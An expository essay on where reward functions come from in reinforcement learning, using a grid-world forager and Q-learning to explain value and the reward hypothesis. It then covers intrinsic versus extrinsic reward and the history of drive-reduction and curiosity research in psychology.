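# Where reward functions come from: intrinsic motivation and the optimal reward problem

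## Agents, rewards and the claim that intelligence is reward maximization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Engineers usually write it by hand for a particular task, with a point for winning a game or a penalty for bumping into a wall. Nobody writes a reward function for an animal, but animals still find food, warmth and sometimes novelty itself rewarding, presumably for reasons related to what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Researchers in psychology and computer science have asked where reward functions come from, what makes one better than another, and why a good one might reward exploring and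 playing as well as eating. Their answers bear on the larger claim that intelligence exists to maximize reward.

### A forager on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. The environment includes the agent's own body, since muscles and sense organs lie outside the part that decides. It also includes whatever computes the reward, even when that computation happens inside an animal's brain.

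In a simple example, a forager moves around a three-by-three grid with a berry bush in the north-east corner. Each trip starts in the south-west corner. At every time step the forager moves one cell north, south, east or west, but a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. When it reaches the bush, it eats, the trip ends, and a new trip begins.

The state is the information available to the agent when it chooses an action. Here the forager's current cell is enough, because once that cell is known, the forager's earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. A state that meets this condition has the Markov property. If the bush moved to a new corner after each meal, and the new corner depended on the old one, the state would also have to include the site of the last meal.

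A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Go east until the wall, then go north" is a policy, and it brings the forager to the bush in four moves. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the bush and 0 for every other move.

The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run, so it needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted return:

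G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the four-move route has rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 and a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. A six-move route to the same berry has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so discounting favours the shorter route. Discounting can also keep the return finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity without discounting, but it adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9.

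The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. For a forager on the direct route, the starting corner has a value of 0.729, the middle of the southern row 0.81, the south-east corner 0.9 and the cell just south of the bush 1. The first three of the four moves on this route earn no reward, so the forager can't use immediate reward to choose them. It can use the values, because they rise with each step towards the bush. Sutton and Barto therefore treat estimating values as central to reinforcement learning, but they consider values secondary to reward because values are predictions of it.

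A real agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, and its current estimate is its learned value function.

### Learning from a berry

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to build the estimate. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry is its current guess at the return from taking that action in that state and choosing the best available actions from then on. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

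Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

Here "max" means the largest entry for any action b available in s′. The quantity in the outer brackets is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every entry start at 0. On its first trip the forager wanders at random until it happens to step north from the cell below the bush. That move earns 1 and ends the trip, so no further reward follows and the new entry is

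0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5.

Every other entry is still 0, because every other move earned nothing and led to a cell whose entries were all 0. On the second trip the forager steps north out of the south-east corner and arrives in the cell below the bush, where the best entry is now 0.5. The reward for this step is 0, but the update gives

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225.

A move that has never produced a reward now has a positive value, because it leads to a place from which the forager once found food. The next move, into the bush, raises that move's entry from 0.5 to 0.75. With more trips, the two entries rise towards their correct values of 0.9 and 1, and the entries for cells further back rise after them.

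An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry could settle on the first route it found, so programmers usually have it act at random a small fraction of the time. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table ends up correct, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless practice, with updates that shrink at a suitable rate, so an agent with a short life may still have a poor table at the end of it.

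### Goals, rewards and intelligence

So far this is a theory of learning. Turning it into a theory of intelligence requires a definition of intelligence. Reinforcement learning researchers like to quote one from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Asked whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could characterize in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. His definition also leaves open what a goal is and whose goals count.

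Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of the reward, a single number that the agent receives. Sutton and Barto defend it mainly by example. To get a robot to walk, researchers have rewarded it at each step in proportion to its forward motion. To get one out of a maze quickly, they give it a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes. A robot that collects empty cans might receive a reward of 1 for each one.

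In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) conclude that if McCarthy is right about intelligence and Sutton is right about goals, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Whether Sutton is right is a separate question. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) began a systematic study of what reward can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions that preferences must meet for Sutton's reward hypothesis to hold, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field ought to relax.

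In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in its environment. They call this the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They argue against giving each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects for vision, parsing sentences for language, or finding the equilibrium of a game for social skill. They think maximizing reward is enough to produce all of these abilities if the environment is rich enough.

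Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel. They treat its brain as the agent, which receives sensations from the body and sends commands to the muscles, and they treat satiation, the opposite of hunger, as the reward. To stay fed in a real wood, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It even needs some social intelligence, because other squirrels steal and bluffing about the location of a cache helps protect it. Remembering and bluffing don't have to be set as separate goals, since both follow from pursuing food where it is hard to get and keep. Silver and colleagues think the reward also helps explain why an animal uses such abilities. For example, describing an animal as a classifier of crocodiles and logs doesn't explain why it tells them apart, whereas the reward of not being eaten does.

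Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities associated with intelligence arise from pursuing many different, ordinary rewards, even when the reward does not directly target them. This is stronger than the trivial claim that any behaviour maximizes some reward function. For example, an agent rewarded for grammatical sentences will maximize its reward by producing them. Silver and colleagues instead imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do really well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters for whether intelligence appears.

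The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end of the game. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these skills, already combined, from winning and losing alone. But Go is an easier case than a squirrel's life, because the rules of Go define winning, so the reward matched exactly the result the designers wanted. A squirrel has no such rules to define its reward. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error could reach general intelligence in practice, but they don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

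Both Silver and colleagues and Bowling and colleagues warn against confusing the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express, with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent will develop in pursuing a single reward. Someone could reject the reward hypothesis because they think justice and mercy can't be measured on a single scale, yet agree that a squirrel seeking satiation will develop a good memory. Someone could also accept that every goal has a matching reward function but doubt that hunger would ever lead to language, however complex the squirrel's environment.

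### Objective, reward and value

Both hypotheses take the reward as given. In the forager example, we set it at 1 for reaching the bush. Suppose instead that natural selection produced the forager. Selection favours foragers that leave more offspring, which we assume depends on how many berries they eat in a lifetime. That standard is the designer's objective, called fitness when the designer is evolution. The forager has no access to this objective and learns instead from its internal reward, a number computed inside its body. This reward could be 1 for eating plus 0.1 for entering a cell it has not visited lately. The forager uses it to build its value function, the table of estimates that guides its moves.

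These three quantities change on different timescales. Fitness is assessed over the forager's whole life. The forager inherits its internal reward function, which stays the same throughout its life, while its value function starts blank and changes with every step. If the bush moves to the north-west corner, the forager has to relearn its value function, but its reward function can stay the same because eating is still worth 1.

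In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulate foraging agents and distinguish between fitness, reward and the discounted sum of rewards. An agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime. The agent learns from discounted sums, with γ at 0.99, of a reward function that the experimenters vary. Even an agent with a reward of exactly 1 per meal is maximizing something slightly different from its fitness, because fitness does not discount later meals.

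Designers ordinarily use their own objective as the agent's internal reward. Sutton and Barto advise them to use the reward to specify what they want done, not how to do it. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game. Singh and colleagues, including Barto, leave open whether the reward should match the objective. They search many reward functions for the one whose agent achieves the highest fitness, and the search does not require that function to resemble the fitness measure.

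This gives a meaning to "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" reward, terms that psychologists have long argued over. Extrinsic reward is for outcomes closely tied to the designer's objective, such as the forager's reward of 1 for eating. Intrinsic reward is for activities only distantly tied to it, such as the reward of 0.1 for visiting a neglected cell, or whatever reward a young animal gets from play. Singh and colleagues regard the difference as one of degree. They point out that even sex only predicts evolutionary success.

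Intrinsic reward is also distinct from learned reward. The forager's 0.1, like its 1 for eating, is a primary reward, built in from the start of its life. The cell below the bush becomes attractive only after the forager has found food next to it. Psychologists call this learned attraction secondary reward, and the value function fills that role in reinforcement learning.

The squirrel in Silver and colleagues' example maximizes satiation, but they also list survival time, freedom from pain and reproductive success as rewards that would require much the same abilities. In the terms used here, satiation is a plausible internal reward and reproductive success is the designer's objective, and a squirrel that pursued only satiation would never mate. Silver and colleagues know this distinction, since Satinder Singh is an author of both papers, and they acknowledge in a footnote to the 2021 article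 that the internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves. They suggest that maximizing fitness may explain the brain an animal is born with, while learning from an intrinsic reward explains the abilities it develops afterwards. But evolution made nuts rewarding to squirrels, so the reward that was supposed to explain the squirrel's intelligence has an explanation of its own. If reward is itself a product of evolution or design, what does defining intelligence as reward maximization explain?

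## Where the reward signal is computed

Sutton and Barto count the machinery that computes an animal's reward as part of the animal's environment, because the general rule in their textbook is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. This can look odd, since an animal's enjoyment of a berry seems to belong to the animal.

The forager on the grid affects its reward when it earns 1 by walking to the bush, but it can't change the reward arbitrarily. It can't decide, for example, that standing in the south-west corner is also worth 1. If it could, it would have no reason to go anywhere, and the reward would no longer define a task. The entries in its value table, by contrast, belong to the agent because its own learning rule rewrites them as it moves.

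The rule depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent could know the formula for its reward and still find it hard to earn any, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube turns and fail to solve it. The rule also doesn't require the boundary between agent and environment to match the edge of the body. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, the turning force on the tyres or the choice of where to go. Each answer puts the boundary in a different place, and in practice researchers settle it when they pick which decisions to study.

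### The critic in the head

The critic is the part of the environment that scores the agent's behaviour. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for the environment, with the critic inside the environment, so it is easy to picture a trainer handing out points. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004) redrew the diagram, splitting the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the body, and an internal part, which contains the critic. The internal environment and the agent together make up the organism.

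When the forager eats the berry, which is in the external environment, the berry produces sensations such as taste. These enter the internal environment, where the critic combines them with the condition of the body, such as blood sugar, and with memories and accumulated knowledge to produce a reward. The agent receives this reward together with the current state and sends back a decision, such as "go north", which the internal environment turns into movement. The agent never has direct contact with the berry. Similarly, a pat on the head starts outside the organism and becomes a reward only when the internal environment converts it into one.

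Singh, Barto and Chentanez thought of the critic as an organism's motivational system, which should be sophisticated enough to serve for many problems without being redesigned for each one. The critic in their simulation gave extra reward when a light or sound changed in a way that the agent had not yet learned to predict. This strains the textbook rule a little, because the agent reduces the reward for a light by learning to predict it, but it still can't set that reward at will.

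Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent's "actions" need not be movements and might include releasing a hormone. He adds that some learning programs have a second component with a similar name, the adaptive critic, which predicts future reward. The adaptive critic is a learned value function, so it is part of the agent.

### Berries, signals and motives

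In everyday speech the berry itself is the reward. Barto prefers to call the critic's output a "reward signal", because neuroscientists distinguish rewards from the signals they produce in the brain. He quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who defines rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more". Schultz's review *Updating dopamine reward signals* likewise uses "rewards" for foods and liquids, and examines the neuronal signals that correspond to them. *Reward processing differences in autism*, a review from 2026, is less strict and allows the word to mean either a pleasant experience or the thing that causes it.

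The dopamine response resembles the correction in the learning rule more than the reward that goes into it. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys and concluded that they code how much a reward's value differs from the prediction. In the forager's case, the critic puts out a reward of 1 every time the forager eats. On the first trip the forager's table predicted 0, so the difference was 1. Once the entry for the last move has risen to 1, the difference is 0, although the berry is just as nourishing.

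If the critic is in the head, every reward signal is internal, but not all motivation is intrinsic. The forager gets an extrinsic reward of 1 for eating and an intrinsic reward of 0.1 for entering a neglected cell. Both come from the same critic, reach the agent by the same route and enter the Q-learning update in the same way. Barto treats this as an advantage, because a program then needs no separate learning system for curiosity. It also means that we can't tell whether a reward is intrinsic or extrinsic from where the brain computes it.

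In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to show that internal motivation isn't always intrinsic. If the child works to avoid being punished by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he works because he dreams of a certain job, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because he is doing the homework for the sake of something else. He is intrinsically motivated only if he works because he enjoys the maths problems. Hunger also arises inside the body, but Oudeyer and Kaplan don't count looking for food as intrinsic motivation, because it serves to keep the metabolism in balance. They do count looking for surprising situations, whatever those happen to be. Their test concerns what makes an activity rewarding, and Singh and colleagues' test concerns how directly the activity serves evolutionary success,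 so neither depends on where the signal originates.

### How much of the boundary is convention

Suppose a berry gives the forager a reward of 1 when the forager is hungry and 0 when it is full. If hunger is part of the agent, the same move into the same cell can give different rewards at different times, so the environment's state and the action no longer determine the reward. Counting hunger as part of the environment fixes this. Each state is then a pair, such as "south-east corner, hungry", so the nine cells give eighteen states, and the reward again depends only on the state and the action.

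Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, calls this "externalizing" hunger. He notes that a modeller can describe even an agent that chooses its own goals as having a fixed reward function and a larger set of states. He keeps a separate level for goals in his own theory partly because an agent has a smaller problem to solve once it has settled on a goal.

A model of an animal has to include hunger, wherever in the model it is placed. In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenters tested them well fed, the rats immediately ran more slowly, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them.

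Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment can change our assessment of what the agent has learned. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play video games from a shrunken copy of the screen. The shrinking step can be treated as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the value function it is supposed to learn is generally different.

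Jiang's smallest example has two equally frequent situations, A and B, and only one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 in both. If the blurring of A and B happens in the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the program's estimate is correct. If the blurring happens in the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong both times. A standard lower bound on what the program will earn is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, although the program earns the same amount in both.

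Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. Judging whether something meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the set of these commitments a reference frame.

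- A person using a stick could be an agent that ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables go into the causal model of it.
- Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour whatsoever, because under it nothing the system does is better than anything else.
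- A fixed policy such as the forager's "go east until the wall, then go north" is adaptive if any change of output in response to input counts. It isn't if adapting means changing the rule itself.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and offer no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because agency could depend on a frame without every frame being equally good. They suggest that researchers might choose frames for their power to predict or explain, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Treating a squirrel as an agent that wants food helps predict what it will do when someone moves its nuts, but treating a rock as an agent that wants to reach the valley predicts nothing that physics doesn't already.

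*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the question is still open partly because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Memory, like reward, is hard to assign to one or the other. In experiments for *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), the environment served as a form of external memory for learning agents, much as footprints in snow save a walker from remembering the route.

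Some researchers think the textbook is wrong to place the reward mechanism in the environment rather than in the agent. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* sets out this objection, which its author shares with Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist known for his work on language, and Hadi Vafaii. An animal's brain has no direct access to the world. It has to infer what is out there from electrical impulses, and it constructs rewards much as it constructs colours from light.

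Part of this disagreement is about the word "agent". If it means the whole organism and not just the part that decides, then Sutton and Barto agree with Goldberg, because they too think the body computes the reward. But under either definition, a critic that has to infer whether something is food can be wrong, for instance about a wax berry. And if the critic relies on what the agent has learned, the agent's learning will affect its rewards, as in the case of the light.

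Keeping reward outside the agent also has a practical advantage. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that a reward in the environment lets researchers compare several agents by one standard, which they can't do if each agent supplies its own. A forager that gave itself a reward of 10 for every step would collect a large total and might still starve. Researchers can still compare such agents if they separate the internal reward from the designer's objective and measure that objective by counting berries.

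### What teaches and what the agent wants

Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, quotes the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield on what they call the paradox of reward. An animal's environment doesn't supply a reward signal, and the animal has no obvious channel for receiving one apart from its ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is just another observation, so something in the animal has to give it a value.

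In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the agent's value estimates and supplies the long-run total that the agent tries to maximize. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) doubts that anything in a human being plays both roles. A signal that corrects value estimates should be simple enough to be innate, like the response to sugar, whereas people's ultimate aims can be as sophisticated as truth or fairness. He discussed the problem on 1 May 2026 at the First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium, held at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

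Nativism, a view he finds implicit in much neuroscience, identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and injury trigger. This suits the learning rules well, since the signals are simple and their triggers stay the same. The problem is that it implies that proving a theorem or loving someone would matter to a person only as a means to more of these signals, and that a button that produced them directly would be better still.

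On the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield's 2019 paper among others, reward is success in reaching goals a person has acquired. Juechems and Summerfield compare these goals to the body's set points for things like temperature. Someone who wants to go to graduate school has such a set point, and reward comes from measuring how far they are from it. This explains how a theorem can be rewarding in itself. But people seem to acquire such goals by learning, and on this theory learning requires a reward to guide it, so it is hard to see how anyone could acquire a first goal.

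In De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the mind still learns from innate signals, but it aims at a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares them to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to judge how far away an object is, although the judgement is about the object and not the signals. Other evidence can count too, so a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having tasted anything.

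In the formal version, an unobserved parameter θ fixes the basic value of each outcome, and the agent learns about θ from its reward signals. The ordinary learning rule still works if the signals are right on average. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2. If the signals for doughnuts scatter evenly around 0.2, the errors cancel out and the estimate settles there. But if healthy eating is what has basic value and the signal responds to sugar, the signal might average 0.9, and the estimate will then settle near 0.9 however many doughnuts the agent eats. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning fails to converge on the true value in such a case.

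The main difficulty is defining basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that this commits him to real values in the world, giving the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy. But in the doughnut example, sugar can be misleading evidence only if there is a correct value for it to misrepresent, and a definition by psychological role doesn't supply one. Reproductive fitness could supply one, and it would explain why sugar tastes good, but it is hard to believe that Kurt is pursuing fitness.

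## From drive reduction to curiosity in psychology

In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought that things are rewarding because they relieve a bodily need. The American psychologist Clark Hull gave this idea its most influential form in the 1940s. His theory explains why berries reward a hungry forager, but it does not allow for a built-in reward for visiting a neglected cell.

### Hull's theory of drives

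In drive reduction theory, a deficit in the body, such as a lack of food, raises a drive, such as hunger. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) lists four needs behind Hull's drives: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain.

The drive then energizes behaviour. It makes the animal more active without telling it where to go. Hull expressed this as a multiplication:

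tendency to respond = drive × habit strength

Suppose a rat at a junction has a left-turn habit of strength 0.6 and a right-turn habit of strength 0.2. Doubling its hunger doubles both tendencies, so the tendency to turn left is still three times as strong. If the rat has no active drive, both tendencies are 0. Mollenauer's rats slowed down as soon as they ran on a full stomach, roughly as this formula predicts.

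Habits come from reinforcement. When a rat turns left and finds food, eating reduces its hunger, and that reduction strengthens the habit of doing whatever it had just done. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies drive reduction, such as the click of a food dispenser, becomes a secondary reinforcer and can then strengthen habits itself.

A secondary reinforcer loses this power unless food sometimes follows it. The forager's value table behaves similarly. Suppose the entry for the last move has risen to 1, then we strip the bush of berries but still end each trip there. With a step size of 0.5, the entry falls to 0.5 after one visit, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three.

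Drive-reduction theory was easy to test because it had to explain everything an animal does with four needs and a learning rule. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Judson Brown still called it "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess" and knew of no other that had led to so much experimental work, although much of that work had by then contradicted it.

### Rewards that met no need

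Henry Nissen reported in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a new part of a maze. This is hard to explain with Hull's theory, because the shock raises a drive and nothing on the far side lowers one. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* reviews similar experiments, including one in which rats learned to turn a wheel that opened the way to a compartment with neither food nor a mate. Rats also learned to tell a bright stimulus from a dark one when the reward for a correct choice was 60 seconds in a maze.

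In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a complex mechanical puzzle to unlatch. The monkeys got no food or water for opening it, but over many hours of handling it they learned to open it without mistakes. In a later experiment, monkeys faced a board of red and green screw eyes, and only the red ones could be removed. Within a few sessions they were reaching for the red ones and mostly ignoring the green, though their only reward was a few seconds with a screw eye. Monkeys kept handling such devices throughout a ten-hour session.

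In a 1953 experiment by Robert Butler, monkeys learned to tell yellow from blue when the reward for a correct choice was a view of what was going on around them. Monkeys would also hold open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch something lively, and other monkeys reliably attracted them. According to a textbook caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, which cites a 1954 paper by Butler and Harlow, a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit. The monkeys could only look at the fruit, so this doesn't show that they preferred watching trains to eating.

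Saccharin provides no energy, so drinking it shouldn't relieve hunger, but Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed in 1950 that it rewards rats. *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (Hebb, 1955) pairs this result with another from Sheffield's group, in which male rats found copulation rewarding even when the experimenters interrupted it. Hebb thought secondary reward could not explain either result.

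The most dramatic evidence began with a surgical mistake, which Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and put it much too far forward. He let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. When he did this while the rat was in a particular corner, the rat kept going back to that corner.

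Olds and Peter Milner moved the experiment to a box in which a rat could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that a 30-second interval counted as time spent responding if the rat pressed at least once. According to a set of revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four of the 15 rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. They responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Three rats with electrodes elsewhere never pressed while the current was on, which suggests that they found the stimulation unpleasant. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the study was weak evidence of how the effect varies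 across the brain, but the effect in the septal area was large.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. With electrodes at some sites in the brain, rats pressed the lever up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats also endured far more painful foot shocks to reach the lever than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach a meal.

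Olds thought this refuted a central idea of drive theory. In the version he described, a drive is a surge of stimulation into the nervous system and a reward is a reduction in that stimulation. An electric current adds stimulation, but rats worked to get it. In an early survey of 76 brain sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11. A defender of Hull could reply that the current imitates a signal that eating normally produces, and Olds believed that it excited cells involved in the effects of food and sex. If so, his experiments count against equating reward with a fall in stimulation, but they don't show what those cells normally respond to. The experiments with monkeys and puzzles are better evidence that the cells respond to more than bodily needs.

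### Could animals have learned to like exploring?

Hull's theory could accommodate curiosity. An animal that explores sometimes finds food, so exploring might become a secondary reinforcer, just as the cell below the bush became attractive to the forager.

Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this. The first is that children begin exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food or relief from pain. *Stimulation Drives* reports that rhesus monkeys also handle objects within days of birth, and that at two to three months they learn simple problems for the chance to handle things. The behavior in the first days is stronger evidence, since a two-month-old monkey has been fed many times.

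The second reason is that exploration doesn't extinguish. The click of a food dispenser stops being rewarding if food never follows it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food. Rats and chimpanzees do lose interest in a new object quite quickly, but their interest returns as soon as the experimenter brings in a different one, so they have tired of the object and not of exploring.

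Everyone in this dispute accepted that exploring helps animals survive. They disagreed about whether each animal learns the value of exploring during its life or is born valuing it. Singh and colleagues think most of the evidence supports the second view, so they count intrinsic rewards, such as the forager's 0.1 for a neglected cell, as primary.

### A drive for everything

Drive theorists could keep most of Hull's theory by adding to the list of drives. Harlow's team proposed a manipulation drive to explain why monkeys solved puzzles without a reward, and others proposed a curiosity drive. The finding that rats would learn in order to run in a wheel suggested an activity drive.

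In some experiments, the animals' behavior did resemble hunger, which grows with deprivation. In one, researchers shut monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours before unlocking a small viewing door, and the monkeys opened it more often after longer confinement. Monkeys also pressed a lever for flashes of light more often after longer periods in the dark. Rats that could control the lighting in their cages gave themselves a nearly constant amount of light each day, as if they were keeping some internal quantity in balance.

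In a 1959 paper, the psychologist Robert White argued that these additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. An exploratory drive doesn't come from a bodily deficit, and exploring has no definite end point comparable to a meal. An animal looking for novelty also seems to be raising the drive, whereas in Hull's theory only lowering a drive is rewarding. The theory implies that animals explore in order to become bored, if boredom is the state in which the exploratory drive is fully reduced.

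Positing such drives also risked circularity. If the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, the drive renames the behaviour instead of explaining it. The confinement experiments partly escape this criticism because they show that something builds up over time and they predict when a monkey will look out, but they don't show what builds up. *Stimulation Drives* argued that most of the findings could be explained by a drive for stimulation and for changes in it, without a desire to learn about the world. Murayama and Jach, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, make a similar complaint about present-day psychology, in which a "need" or "motive" often stands in for a mental process that nobody has described.

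### How much stimulation is best

Hebb, a Canadian psychologist whose department included Olds and Milner, had once believed that psychology did not need the concept of drives. He reasoned that the brain is active by nature, so psychologists only had to explain the direction its activity takes. Events at a city school gave him some encouragement. About 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 learned one day that they no longer had to work. Pupils who disrupted others were sent out to play as punishment, and those who behaved well got more work as a reward. Within a day or two, all of them preferred working, within limits.

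An experiment by Hebb's colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott changed his mind. They paid students $20 a day, far more than the students could earn elsewhere, to lie still with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. The students were content for four to eight hours. Then they wanted stimulation of almost any kind, and some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours for a recorded talk warning six-year-olds about alcohol. One student who needed the money left for a job at hard labour that paid $7 or $8 a day. Hebb was most troubled that the students could no longer think coherently, because a few quiet hours shouldn't disrupt thought if it is self-sustaining.

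Hebb concluded that a sight or sound gives the brain specific information and also raises general arousal, which the brain needs in order to use that information. He identified arousal with drive. An increase in arousal is rewarding when arousal is low, and a decrease is rewarding when it is high. This explains why people seek out thrillers and difficult games of bridge but freeze in a burning building. Hebb admitted that not every mild threat or puzzle is attractive, and that nobody had yet worked out the rules for which ones are.

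Daniel Berlyne spent much of his career studying what arouses curiosity. He proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity do, and that each sets off mental processes that conflict with one another. An animal with a woman's face, for example, prompts two incompatible responses. Like Hebb, Berlyne thought a moderate amount of novelty was best, because large amounts become unpleasant. Many theories of learning use surprise to correct an animal's predictions, but Berlyne thought it also moves the animal to investigate.

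A theory that animals prefer intermediate complexity is hard to refute if the experimenter can decide afterwards which level was intermediate. In 1957, William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise made a prediction that was easier to refute. They argued that experience makes a pattern seem simpler, so an animal's preferences should shift towards more complexity and seldom the other way. They put rats one at a time in a figure-of-eight runway, with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes were more complex to a running rat because they flickered past, while the horizontal ones looked almost constant. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later moved to the vertical ones, but rats that started with the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the choice was between horizontal stripes and a plain wall, the rats shifted towards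 the stripes, so they weren't simply fond of vertical lines.

### Competence and payment

White himself proposed that exploring, handling things and running about all serve competence, an animal's ability to deal effectively with its surroundings. He called the urge behind them effectance motivation and thought it operated between bouts of hunger and other emergencies. On this view, a child who keeps throwing a spoon on the floor is finding out what she can make happen. Robert Woodworth had expressed a similar idea in 1918, when he wrote of the pleasure of being a cause.

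Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on this in self-determination theory, which holds that people have psychological needs for competence, relatedness (connection with others), and autonomy (a sense that their actions are their own). The theory predicts that paying people for something they enjoy could make them enjoy it less, because feeling controlled by the payment undermines their sense of autonomy.

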